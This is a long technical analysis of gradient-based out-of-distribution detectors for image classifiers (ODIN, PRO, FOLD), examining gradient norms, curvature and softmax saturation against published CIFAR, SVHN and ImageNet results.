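The chain rule makes it plausible that changes to an unfamiliar image shrink along with its features. If a layer turns features φ into σ(Wφ + b), where σ is ReLU, a small change dφ becomes D·W·dφ, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. A change to the pixels therefore passes through the same weight matrices as the image. If the changes also fall largely outside the directions to which the weights respond, they shrink in each layer as the features do. Small losses compound across layers, so if ten layers each pass on 90% of what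 they would for a familiar image, the final change is only about 35% as large as it would be for that image.

But the slope can be large even when the signal is weak. The unit with weights (10, 0) outputs 0 for the features (0, 1), yet its response changes by 10 for each unit of change in the first feature. The earlier layers determine whether changing the pixels can change that feature. The gradient is sure to vanish only along paths where units have switched off, because a unit that is off blocks both the signal and any small change to it.

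The rank-one networks in the theorem show the problem. When every weight matrix has rank one, the first layer reduces the image to a single number s = v·x, where v is the only direction the layer responds to. As long as s is positive, the later layers only multiply it by a constant C, so the output is C·s. With C = 4, a familiar input with s = 3 gives an output of 12, and an unfamiliar one with s = 0.1 gives 0.4. Both have the same gradient, 4v, so the step raises both outputs by the same amount. The idealised network that best explains why the output shrinks therefore has the same slope at both inputs.

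Layer normalisation, which is standard in vision transformers, can reverse the effect. It rescales each input's features to a fixed spread, so if the features are half as large, it multiplies them, and any small changes in them, by twice as much. Other things being equal, weaker features would then produce steeper slopes.

The equal-score measurement is also a problem for the second explanation. If an unfamiliar image has the same logit gap as a familiar one, its signal has not been lost by the time it reaches the output, unless the biases produce the gap. However, Kang and colleagues found that the biases of the last layers alone push the output towards equal probabilities, which means a gap near zero. Biases in earlier layers could still contribute, since their effect depends on which units the image switches on.

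Euler's theorem implies that the logit gap in a network without biases equals the sum of each pixel's value multiplied by its slope. Suppose that a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a logit gap of 8, but that their gradient norms are 1,000 and 500, respectively. The products sum to 8 for both images, so the familiar image's extra 500 adds nothing to its gap. The extra slopes cancel one another in the sum or belong to black pixels. The step can still raise the gap through these slopes, because it changes each pixel separately in the direction that increases the gap.

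## Explanations from consistent local gradients

Consistent local gradients could explain why familiar images respond more than unfamiliar ones with the same score, which neither wide logit gaps nor fading signals explain. The step is based on the gradient at the original image, so it works best if the gradient changes little along the way. Gu, Qiao and Li claim in *Gradient Short-Circuit* that the directions that strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent around a familiar image and conflict with one another around an unfamiliar one. If this holds for pixel gradients, a step could raise confidence more for a familiar image even when both images start with equally steep gradients.

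### The gain to second order

Write F for the logit gap, which determines the softmax score almost completely at T = 1000, and s for the signs of its input gradient. The confidence-raising step then moves the image from x to x + εs. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion gives

F(x + εs) ≈ F(x) + ε · ‖∇F(x)‖₁ + ½ε² · sᵀHs

Here H is the Hessian, a table whose entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for input value i changes as value j changes. For a CIFAR-10 image it has about 9.4 million entries. The curvature along the sign vector, sᵀHs, is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by s_i·s_j. If this curvature is negative, the slope falls as the image moves and the step gains less than the gradient at x predicts, while positive curvature makes it gain more.

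Suppose that two images both have a gradient norm of 1,000, but that the curvature along the step is −100,000 for the familiar one and −500,000 for the unfamiliar one:

| Step size ε | Gain of the familiar image | Gain of the unfamiliar image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0995 | 0.0975 | 0.002 |
| 0.0014 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 0.002 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.20 |

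For a tiny step, the familiar and unfamiliar images have almost equal gains. At 0.004, the largest step that Liang and colleagues tried, the unfamiliar image has lost everything it gained in the first half of the step. The difference between the two gains quadruples whenever the step doubles, whereas a difference caused by gradient norm would only double.

Curvature can have either sign, but disorder can be expected to reduce the gain. The vector s matches the sign of every slope at x, so F initially rises at the full rate ‖∇F(x)‖₁. Further along, the perturbation lowers F through any input value whose slope has changed sign. If those values account for a fifth of the sum of absolute slopes, and the sum is unchanged, F rises at only 60% of the original rate.

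### How switching units bend the path

In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the logits with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the input Hessian depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function, which for ReLU is zero except where its two linear pieces meet. The gradient of the logits therefore changes only where a unit switches from one piece to the other.

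A network with one input u and two ReLU units is enough to show the effect:

F(u) = ReLU(u) − 1.5 · ReLU(u − 1)

At u = 0.5 only the first unit is on, so the slope is 1 and the second derivative is 0. A step of 0.5 gains the predicted 0.5. Past u = 1 the second unit switches on and the slope becomes −0.5, so a step of 1.5 gains nothing and a step of 2 loses 0.25. A tenfold larger initial slope would not prevent this if the second unit's weight grew in proportion. No derivative at the starting point reflects this change in slope, because the second unit contributes nothing there.

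For the second-order formula to be useful in such a network, H has to describe the change in slope over a distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compute it by comparing gradients at two separate points:

Hz ≈ [∇F(x + hz) − ∇F(x)]/h

They applied this to the loss and kept h finite to capture changes across a neighbourhood. With z = s and h = ε, the comparison covers the same distance as the step.

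Their experiments show that one long step can be much less effective than many short ones on familiar images. They attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 test images, changing no colour value by more than 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The network still classified 38.0% of the images correctly after a single gradient-sign step, but only 0.2% after 20 smaller steps, each with a freshly computed gradient. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples flattened the loss and brought the two figures much closer, to 61.0% and 56.9%. These results show that slopes around familiar images are far from constant over this distance. However, the limit of 4 levels is about 11 times ODIN's typical ε of 0.0014, so the results don't show that ODIN's own steps go wrong.

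The sign step is also a demanding test of linearity because it moves every value by the full ε. Its Euclidean length is therefore ε√n, the greatest possible when no value may move further than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the linear approximation improves as this length shrinks. They found the same in ReLU networks, where the usual argument from second derivatives doesn't strictly apply.

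Gradients may stay more consistent around familiar images, since Novak and colleagues and Humayun and colleagues found fewer region boundaries near the data in some networks. But the number of boundaries a step crosses matters less than how much the slope changes at each one. A single unit that sharply lowers the slope of the logit gap can reduce the step's effect more than many units that hardly change it.

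### What *Gradient Short-Circuit* measured

Gu, Qiao and Li's evidence for consistent directions is a plot. They took features from the last block of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers, projected them onto a plane, and drew an arrow at each image to show its local gradient. The arrows for the house numbers are large and scattered, while those for CIFAR-10 are more uniform. They report no number for how well the gradients around any one image agree.

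These are again gradients with respect to late features, not pixels, which undermines the claim about neighbourhoods. With a linear last layer, the gradient is exactly the same at every nearby point where the prediction is the same, so gradients are perfectly consistent around familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Gradients at different images can still point in different directions, but the claim is about consistency around a single image.

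The paper has two sets of numbers that might seem to fill the gap. The first is the basis for its claim about concentration. On average, the 50 largest entries of the feature gradient made up 25.7% of the sum of absolute entries for ImageNet images and 40.6% for iNaturalist images. This is little evidence about consistency, because a gradient can be constant or erratic however concentrated it is.

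The other set is closer to the point. Gu, Qiao and Li set the features with the largest gradients to zero, predicted the new output from the gradient and compared the prediction with the true output. They did this for 500 CIFAR-100 images and 500 house numbers:

| Score | Average error, familiar | Average error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) | 0.06 | 0.10 |
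| Softmax score | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ODIN's score | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The linear prediction is worse for unfamiliar images on all three scores, as the explanation requires. But these are absolute errors, and the method is designed to change the outputs of unfamiliar images more. A larger change can produce a larger error even if the response is equally linear. If the energy changed by 2 for a typical familiar image and by 4 for an unfamiliar one, the errors would be 3% and 2.5% of those changes. With a linear last layer, the predicted logits would be exact, so the errors must come from a nonlinear stage between the altered features and the logits, or from the implementation.

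The method works well as a detector. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its FPR95 averaged 7.9% over six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 24.6% for ODIN. On CIFAR-100, zeroing the 5% of features with the largest gradients gave an FPR95 of 25.8%, while zeroing a random 5% gave 45.3%. This is good evidence that the features with large weights are useful for detection, but it doesn't show how the slopes change when the pixels change.

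### Flatness around features and parameters

Park and colleagues found that familiar images lie in flatter parts of the loss landscape, which sounds similar to having consistent slopes. The large differences in curvature described earlier are with respect to the network's parameters. Their detector, FOLD, uses curvature with respect to the features before the last layer, which takes much less computation. Neither is measured with respect to the pixels, so the work bears on the confidence-raising step only by analogy.

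FOLD starts from the energy, L = log Σ_j exp(f_j). Its score is based on the trace of the feature Hessian, the sum of the curvatures along all the feature axes. With a linear last layer, their formula works out to

tr(∇²L) = Σ_i p_i‖w_i‖² − ‖Σ_i p_i w_i‖²

where w_i is the row of weights for class i, p_i is its probability and the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. This is the spread of the classes' weight vectors, with likelier classes counting for more. If one class has nearly all the probability there is almost no spread, so a confident prediction is automatically flat.

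For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average trace was 0.16 on familiar images, 1.18 on near unfamiliar ones and 1.36 on far ones. On CIFAR-100, the trace was higher on near unfamiliar images (1.39) than on far ones (1.26), but familiar images were still the flattest at 0.55.

Park and colleagues support the pattern with a theorem about two classes. The familiar features follow two Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and a linear classifier separates them. For unfamiliar features, the means are rotated by a matrix R and multiplied by a number c. If

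c · |μᵀΣ⁻¹Rμ| ≤ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

then the expected trace is at least as large for unfamiliar features as for familiar ones. The left side says how far the unfamiliar means lie from the decision boundary, in the classifier's own units, and the right side says the same for the familiar means. So the theorem assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the boundary on average, where the classifier is less sure, and derives that the energy curves more there. It doesn't cover an unfamiliar input that the network places deep inside a class. Park and colleagues describe the result as intuition and not a guarantee for deep networks with many classes.

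FOLD averaged 87.2% AUROC over four benchmarks, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, compared with 84.1% for ODIN. It reached this after shrinking long feature vectors, which would otherwise saturate the softmax and make the curvature vanish. Much of its success seems to come from the probabilities alone. When Park and colleagues used the Hessian with respect to the logits, which ignores the weight vectors, the average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 86.8% for the feature version in the same comparison.

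The mathematical link to the input step is real, but it doesn't help the explanation. At T = 1, log S is the top logit minus the energy, so within one linear region any curvature in log S comes from the energy. Suppose the lower logits are equal and the logit gap rises at a constant rate m along the step. The slope of log S is then (1 − S)·m, and its curvature is −S(1 − S)·m². An image with a score of 0.99 has about a twenty-fifth of the curvature of one with a score of 0.5, but only a fiftieth of the slope. A landscape can therefore be flat simply because the score has little room left to rise. Relative to its slope, the image with the higher score curves about twice as much, so it loses a larger fraction of the predicted gain.

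### Testing the explanation

Consistency can't explain the gradient norms that Liang and colleagues reported. They computed each norm at the unaltered image, so slopes further away don't affect it. If familiar images differed only in having more consistent slopes, familiar and unfamiliar images with equal scores would have equal norms, but they didn't. Consistency can at most add to an advantage that familiar images already have.

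This explanation predicts that familiar images should keep or extend their lead as ε grows, because curvature should reduce the gains of unfamiliar images first. The lead should shrink only when the step is too long for familiar images as well. ODIN's results roughly fit this prediction. Detection improves up to a moderate ε and gets worse at very large ones, and Liang and colleagues suggest that higher-order terms cause the decline.

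A perfectly linear network could also produce the same curve. Without curvature, the logit gap after the step is U₁ + ε·‖∇U₁‖₁. As ε grows, the starting gap matters less, until the detector ranks images almost entirely by gradient norm. If the norm alone separates the groups less well than the gap and norm combined, detection must eventually get worse. For example, at ε = 0.0014, a familiar image with a starting gap of 5 and a norm of 1,000 reaches a gap of 6.4, while an unfamiliar one with a starting gap of 3 and a norm of 1,500 reaches 5.1. The gaps are equal at ε = 0.004, and beyond that the unfamiliar image has the larger one. The decline is therefore weak evidence for curvature, and even weaker evidence that unfamiliar images have more of it.

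The images of house numbers that overshot in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment come closest to the predicted failure. But large slopes alone would be enough to make a point overshoot, even if it moved in a straight line.

Consistency is not a reliable sign of familiarity either. In Ulmer and Cinà's limit, the input ends up in a single linear region, where the slopes of its logits are perfectly consistent even though the input is extremely unfamiliar.

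### Separating consistency from size

The gain from a step can be split exactly into the two things at issue:

F(x + εs) − F(x) = ε · ‖∇F(x)‖₁ · R(ε)

R(ε) is the fraction of the predicted gain that the step delivers. It is 1 if the slopes stay constant and negative if the step produces a loss instead of a gain. At ε = 0.0014, an image with a norm of 1,000 and an R of 0.6 gains 0.84, and so does one with a norm of 600 and an R of 1. Explaining an image's gain therefore requires both its norm and its R.

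Measuring R(ε) for familiar and unfamiliar images with equal starting scores, at steps from nearly zero to 0.004, would settle whether gradient size alone explains the stronger response or consistency also contributes. F should be the logit gap, because softmax saturation at T = 1 would lower R even if the network were linear. If only size matters, familiar images will have larger gradient norms, but their R curve will coincide with that of unfamiliar images. If consistency also matters, R will fall at smaller steps for unfamiliar images.

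Research on adversarial training already has most of the tools needed. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the absolute difference between the actual and the predicted change, which would have to be divided by the predicted change to remove the effect of size. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) defines a normalised curvature, C = ‖H‖/‖∇F‖₂, as the size of the Hessian divided by that of the gradient, and shows that a change of length r alters the output by at most about r‖∇F‖₂(1 + ½rC). *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tracks the 1-norm of the loss gradient and this normalised curvature as an image moves in the attack direction, which is nearly the experiment needed here.

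Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It is 1 if the function is linear there and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated, whatever their size. They found that it collapsed on CIFAR-10 test images at the onset of catastrophic overfitting, when accuracy under one-step attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7% and accuracy under multi-step attacks fell from 40.1% to zero.

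Slopes may change faster along the confidence-raising step than towards a random neighbour. In the ordinary ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the cosine between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature had an average absolute value of 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The slopes therefore have to be compared along the step itself.

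## Cases where the pattern disappears or reverses

In some of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the best step size for the confidence-raising perturbation was zero, meaning that the perturbation did not help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On later benchmarks, the perturbation often coincides with much worse detection of unfamiliar inputs, and lowering the confidence of every input can work better.

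### Step sizes of zero

LSUN (crop), a set of patches cut from photographs of scenes, is the clearest exception. For all three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best step size found was ε = 0, meaning no perturbation. Even the smallest nonzero step tested, 0.0002 or about a twentieth of a brightness level, did not lower FPR95 on the tuning images. The gain from such a small step should depend mostly on the gradient norm, so patches with scores near the threshold probably had norms at least as large as those of CIFAR-10 images with the same scores.

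A longer step made both networks wrongly accept more of the patches. At T = 1000, the DenseNet wrongly accepted 8.1% without a step and 13.8% with ε = 0.0014, the value chosen by tuning on any of the other six sets. For the 28-layer Wide ResNet, the figure rose from 21.8% to between 28.1% and 31.3%, depending on the tuning set. ODIN still beat the softmax baseline, which wrongly accepted 39.3% with the DenseNet and 35.0% with the Wide ResNet, but only because the high temperature helped more than the step hurt.

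The exception does not come from the patches alone, because their best step size depends on what the network learned to classify:

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-80 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |

CIFAR-80 consists of 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Leaving out the other 20 classes reduced the best step size, ε, to a nineteenth of its value for both Wide ResNets but hardly changed it for the DenseNet. Such large changes suggest that the best ε is a poor measure of how strong the pattern is. If FPR95 varies little with ε, small chance differences in the tuning images can determine which value is best.

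The 20 omitted classes, called CIFAR-20, served as unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones for the networks trained on CIFAR-80. The best step sizes were very small, from 0.00005 to 0.0002, and the search left the temperature at 1, so the step alone produced the improvement. FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1% for the DenseNet, and by 2.1 and 4.0 percentage points for the two Wide ResNets. Familiar images apparently still responded slightly more strongly to the step.

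By contrast, a step of ε = 0.0028 in the same DenseNet, again at T = 1, cut FPR95 on uniform noise from 100% to 0.9%. This is one of the largest effects of the step alone in the ODIN paper, although a step of that size may also have overshot on the noise images.

Liang and colleagues use two images to illustrate why near sets are hard: an apple from CIFAR-80 and a red pepper from CIFAR-20. Their DenseNet produced similar logits for both, and in each case the second and third largest logits were close to the largest. If a network's logits for two images are this similar, there is little reason to expect one image to have much steeper slopes than the other.

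They also used ε = 0 for a classifier of MNIST digits, but this is weaker evidence about the pattern. On four of the five unfamiliar sets, the plain softmax score already had an FPR95 of 0.2% or lower, so a step had almost no room to improve it. Only notMNIST, a set of printed letters, had a higher FPR95, which the high temperature lowered from 10.3% to 8.7%.

### Larger images and new styles

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* reports that the perturbation step brought no further improvement on ImageNet, so its experiments there use ODIN with ε = 0. For a 101-layer ResNet, ODIN without the perturbation had an average FPR95 of 73.0% over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 77.0% for the plain softmax score. The table labels this method ODIN, but the whole difference comes from the temperature.

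Hsu and colleagues asked what kind of unfamiliarity ODIN can detect. They used DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes of object in several styles, and trained a 34-layer ResNet on photographs of 173 of the classes. The unfamiliar images then differed from the training data in class (which they call semantic shift), in style (non-semantic shift) or in both:

| Unfamiliar images | New classes | New style | AUROC, plain softmax | AUROC, ODIN |
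|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes | No | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Sketches | No | Yes | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Sketches | Yes | Yes | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Quick drawings | No | Yes | 78.8% | 96.4% |
| Quick drawings | Yes | Yes | 80.5% | 96.9% |

ODIN improved detection wherever the style changed but worsened it where only the classes changed. Photographs of new classes are also closest to the usual use of such a detector, which is to catch objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. FPR95 on these photographs hardly changed (84.7% without ODIN and 84.6% with it), so the loss of AUROC came mostly from images that a threshold at that level does not affect.

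This version of ODIN combines T = 1000 with a step size chosen from familiar images alone, which tends to produce large steps. The table therefore can't show whether the temperature or the step caused the loss, or whether a smaller step would have avoided it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split on ImageNet. For a standard ResNet-50, ODIN raised FPR95 from 65.7% to 72.5% on near sets and lowered it from 51.5% to 44.0% on far ones. (The text of their appendix describes the far result as a loss, but the table there shows an improvement.) Using the largest logit as the score, with no step and no softmax, gave better results than ODIN on both groups, 67.8% on near sets and 38.2% on far ones, so the step probably contributed nothing to ODIN's improvement on far images.

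### A detector that lowers confidence

Chen and colleagues presented a detector built on the opposite assumption at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. They call it PRO, for "Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection". It pushes the confidence of every input down and relies on unfamiliar inputs to lose more. Their central claim compares two averages:

E_unfamiliar[Δ(x)] > E_familiar[Δ(x)], where Δ(x) = max |S(x) − S(x + δ)|

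The maximum covers every change δ that moves no input value by more than ε, and S can be the softmax score or another detection score. The absolute value counts rises as well as falls, so the claim as written is broader than the detector needs. It therefore also contradicts the idea that familiar inputs respond more, if the claim and the idea concern the same score and images.

PRO computes its score in four steps:

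1. Record the score of the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input values.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Repeat K times, recording the score each time, and return the lowest value recorded.

If the recorded scores are 0.98, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.89, PRO returns the lowest, 0.86. Taking the lowest score matters because a step down the gradient can overshoot and raise the score, as it did for many unfamiliar images when Chen and colleagues used a large step. ODIN takes a single step and keeps the resulting score.

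They tested PRO on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the two near and four far sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. PRO-MSP is the version that lowers the softmax score at T = 1:

| | Plain softmax | Energy | ODIN | PRO-MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average FPR95 | 37.2% | 48.2% | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Average AUROC | 89.8% | 90.0% | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (near) | 53.1% | 66.6% | 77.0% | 38.2% |
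| FPR95 on MNIST (far) | 23.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% | 28.7% |

PRO-MSP lowered FPR95 on all of the six sets except MNIST, with the largest reductions on the near-OOD sets. The average AUROC barely changed, so the benefit is mainly among the familiar images with the lowest scores and the unfamiliar images with similar scores.

### Robust training and larger problems

Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it, should make PRO work better. Suppose this training keeps the average loss on familiar inputs below L, even under the worst small perturbation. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, so the average of log p stays above −L and, by Jensen's inequality, the average of p stays above exp(−L). If L is 0.1, familiar inputs keep an average softmax score of at least about 0.905 after the perturbation, assuming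 the network's top class is the true one.

This limits how far the scores of familiar inputs can fall, but not those of unfamiliar inputs. The conclusion that unfamiliar inputs lose more depends on the usual assumption that training does nothing to stabilise the network on them. The argument also does not quite fit the paper's main robust network, chosen for its accuracy on corrupted images, because a network can withstand ordinary corruptions and still have a high loss under the worst small change.

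Robust training does not guarantee that the downward step will help. On that network, PRO-MSP reduced average FPR95 from 32.9% to 26.4%. PRO reduced average FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8% when applied to generalised entropy, another score computed from the softmax probabilities. On three other robust CIFAR-10 networks, however, PRO-MSP raised average FPR95 on two of them, from 21.4% to 23.1% and from 25.2% to 29.1%, and barely changed it on the third, from 25.2% to 25.1%.

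The effect also faded on datasets with more classes. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, average FPR95 was 57.4% without PRO-MSP and 57.7% with it. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell by less than a percentage point for near unfamiliar images and rose by 1.4 points for far ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to familiar images having larger losses in networks with more classes. In their ImageNet plots, the scores of many familiar images hardly change, but those of a sizeable group fall sharply.

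Saturation could account for much of this. A network choosing among 100 or 1,000 classes is usually less confident, so fewer of its familiar images start with a softmax confidence so close to 1 that a change in their logits barely affects it.

### Why ODIN did badly

Chen and colleagues blame the perturbation step, which they think raises the scores of near images while familiar images already score too close to the maximum to gain. This makes sense for the softmax score at T = 1, but ODIN normally uses T = 1000, where no ceiling keeps familiar scores from rising. If near images still catch up at that temperature, their logit gaps must grow faster than those of familiar images.

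The table has no row for T = 1000 without a step, so it can't separate the effect of the step from that of the temperature. The energy score is a rough substitute for that row because it also uses the logits without a ceiling and leaves the image unaltered. Replacing softmax with energy raised average FPR95 by 11.0 points, from 37.2% to 48.2%. ODIN's average FPR95 was another 15.6 points higher.

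By this rough estimate, about two fifths of ODIN's deficit in FPR95 would have arisen without any perturbation. For AUROC, however, the perturbation is the more likely cause of ODIN's loss, because energy scored slightly higher than softmax while ODIN scored 3.7 points below energy. Energy is an imperfect control because it depends on the absolute size of the logits, whereas ODIN's score at T = 1000 depends on the gaps between them.

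### Whether the two findings conflict

To first order, a small step up or down changes log S by the same amount, ε‖g‖₁, where g is again the gradient of log S. An image that gains more than another from the upward step must therefore also lose more from the downward one. So the opposite directions of the ODIN and PRO perturbations can't by themselves explain why their findings conflict. The score, the step length, the images or the networks must also differ.

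The difference between scores is easy to see in the earlier pair of images, whose logit gaps of 12 and 6 rose by 35%. Now let the step lower both gaps by 35%:

| Measure | Familiar image | Loss | Unfamiliar image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap U₁ | 12 → 7.8 | 4.2 | 6 → 3.9 | 2.1 |
| S at T = 1000 | 0.10109 → 0.10070 | 0.00038 | 0.10054 → 0.10035 | 0.00019 |
| S at T = 1 | 0.99994 → 0.9963 | 0.0036 | 0.978 → 0.846 | 0.13 |

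At T = 1000, the familiar image loses twice as much as the unfamiliar one, but at T = 1 the unfamiliar image loses about 37 times as much as the familiar one. With an upward step, the same image responds more at each temperature, although the ratio at T = 1 is about 350. The amounts depend on the step's direction because the softmax curve is steeper below the starting point than above it.

The difference in temperature can therefore explain why Chen and colleagues' whole-group comparisons at T = 1 differ from Liang and colleagues' at T = 1000. Saturation is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that softmax scores vary more smoothly around an image than energy does, though they suggest a different explanation, that training constrains the logits less directly than the probabilities.

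Saturation can't explain why PRO detects unfamiliar images better. A short step can only change the order of images with nearly equal scores, and such images are equally saturated. If PRO-MSP improves detection with a short step, unfamiliar images must lose more confidence than familiar ones that started at nearly the same score. Liang and colleagues found instead that familiar images respond more strongly at equal scores, including at T = 1.

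PRO-MSP's steps seem short. The example settings for CIFAR-10 are three steps of 0.0003 on standardised pixel values. If standardising divides the original values by 0.25, the total change is at most about 0.0002 on ODIN's scale, roughly the smallest nonzero step on the grid Liang and colleagues describe.

The tempered version, PRO-MSP-T, provides a further test on CIFAR-10. It used T = 1000, a temperature at which saturation plays no part, and five steps of 0.001. Under the same assumption about standardising, these steps add up to about 0.00125, close to ODIN's usual 0.0014. If familiar images lost more at this temperature, as in the worked example, pushing scores down should have made detection worse. But average FPR95 was 31.9%, far below the energy score's 48.2% and almost the same as PRO-MSP's 31.4%. The size of the effect is uncertain without a result for T = 1000 with no perturbation,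 but the temperature account gives no reason to expect detection this good.

On ImageNet, the example settings for PRO-MSP-T are T = 10 and a single step of 0.00001, which barely perturbs the input. So for a high-temperature score on ImageNet, one group of researchers found no use for perturbations that raise confidence, and another found hardly any use for those that lower it.

### Curvature as a possible way out

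Step length could in principle make both findings true of the same images. With the second-order term included, an image whose slope falls along the upward path gains less than ε‖g‖₁ going up and loses more than ε‖g‖₁ going down. The earlier pair of images with equal gradient norms of 1,000 shows the effect. The familiar image had a curvature of −100,000 along the step and the unfamiliar one −500,000. For ε = 0.0014, the logit gap changes as follows:

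| | Gain from the upward step | Loss from the downward step |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.91 | 1.89 |

The familiar image gains more and loses less, so both detectors would separate the two images better. In general, this requires the familiar image to have higher (less negative) curvature, and half of ε times the difference in curvature to exceed any difference in gradient norm.

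If this were common, ODIN and PRO would often both succeed on the same network and unfamiliar set. There is little sign of this in the results of Chen and colleagues, who tested both detectors on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with six unfamiliar sets. In none of the 30 combinations did ODIN and PRO-MSP both have a higher AUROC than the plain softmax score. ODIN and the tempered PRO-MSP-T both beat the plain softmax score on MNIST for three of the networks, but PRO-MSP-T scored below energy each time, so its advantage there probably came from the temperature. ODIN's settings may have been poorly suited to some of these networks, but the results look much more like the simple symmetry, in which perturbing in one direction helps when perturbing in the opposite direction hurts.

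### Handwritten digits and house numbers

Two of the far sets show this symmetry especially clearly. The AUROC values below are for three of the CIFAR-10 networks: the ordinary ResNet-18, the main robust network, and a ResNeXt trained with AugMix image augmentation.

| Network | Unfamiliar set | Softmax, no step | PRO-MSP, downward | Energy, no step | ODIN, upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST digits | 92.6% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
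| Ordinary | SVHN house numbers | 91.5% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Main robust | MNIST digits | 94.1% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Main robust | SVHN house numbers | 90.9% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 66.6% |
| AugMix | MNIST digits | 96.1% | 94.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| AugMix | SVHN house numbers | 90.8% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 73.9% |

Chen and colleagues used MNIST and SVHN to test ten networks, five trained on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, in all ten networks, PRO-MSP had a lower AUROC than plain softmax and ODIN had a higher one. On SVHN, PRO-MSP had a higher AUROC than plain softmax in all ten, and ODIN had a lower one in nine.

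Comparing plain softmax with PRO-MSP isolates the effect of the perturbation step better, because both use a temperature of 1. ODIN's results combine the effects of the step and the temperature, but using energy as the reference changes little. ODIN scored below energy on SVHN for all five CIFAR-10 networks and above it on MNIST for four of them.

Most likely, handwritten digits respond less than familiar images with similar scores, as Liang and colleagues would predict, while house numbers respond more. Both belong to the far group, so the distinction between near and far does not explain the difference. Within a single network, whether familiar images respond more strongly depends on which unfamiliar images they are compared with.

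Other results on house-number images (SVHN) support this. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a small confidence-raising step moved the features of SVHN images further than those of CIFAR-10 images. Hsu and colleagues tested a version of ODIN on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, and its performance also dropped most on SVHN.

They contrast this with an earlier result in which ODIN reached 95.5% AUROC on SVHN with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their own DenseNet scored 88.1% with plain softmax. However, the earlier experiment tuned ODIN's settings on SVHN, and such tuning can reduce the perturbation size to zero, as it did for the LSUN patches.

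The effect of ODIN can depend on the network even when both datasets stay the same. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2% in the DenseNet of Liang and colleagues but raised it from 53.1% to 77.0% in the ResNet-18 of Chen and colleagues. Different temperatures and step sizes may explain part of the difference. The downward step greatly improved detection on the same pair in the ResNet-18, so the CIFAR-100 images probably did respond more than CIFAR-10 images with similar scores in that network.

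### Tests with random noise in 2026

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) supports the idea that scores are less stable for unfamiliar inputs, but it uses random noise instead of a perturbation in a chosen direction. The method adds noise to an image repeatedly and measures how widely its generalised-entropy score varies. It uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

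For a CIFAR-10 network, images from all six unfamiliar sets scattered more than familiar ones. Scatter alone detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 70.5%, compared with 83.7% for the median score. It worked best on SVHN (78.2%) and worse on MNIST (64.7%) and textures (61.1%). The house numbers in SVHN thus stand out again as unusually responsive, but the MNIST digits also scattered more than familiar images, which is the reverse of what the PRO results suggest.

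Two differences could explain the discrepancy. Noise of a given size changes a score in proportion to the 2-norm of the score's gradient, not the 1-norm. The scatter also compares whole groups of images, so familiar images may look stable partly because their probabilities are saturated.

Stoica and colleagues describe ODIN and PRO as opposing ways of exploiting the same instability of unfamiliar inputs. That description fits PRO but not ODIN. A small confidence-raising step helps ODIN only when familiar images respond more than unfamiliar images with similar scores, so greater instability in the unfamiliar images would make ODIN less effective.

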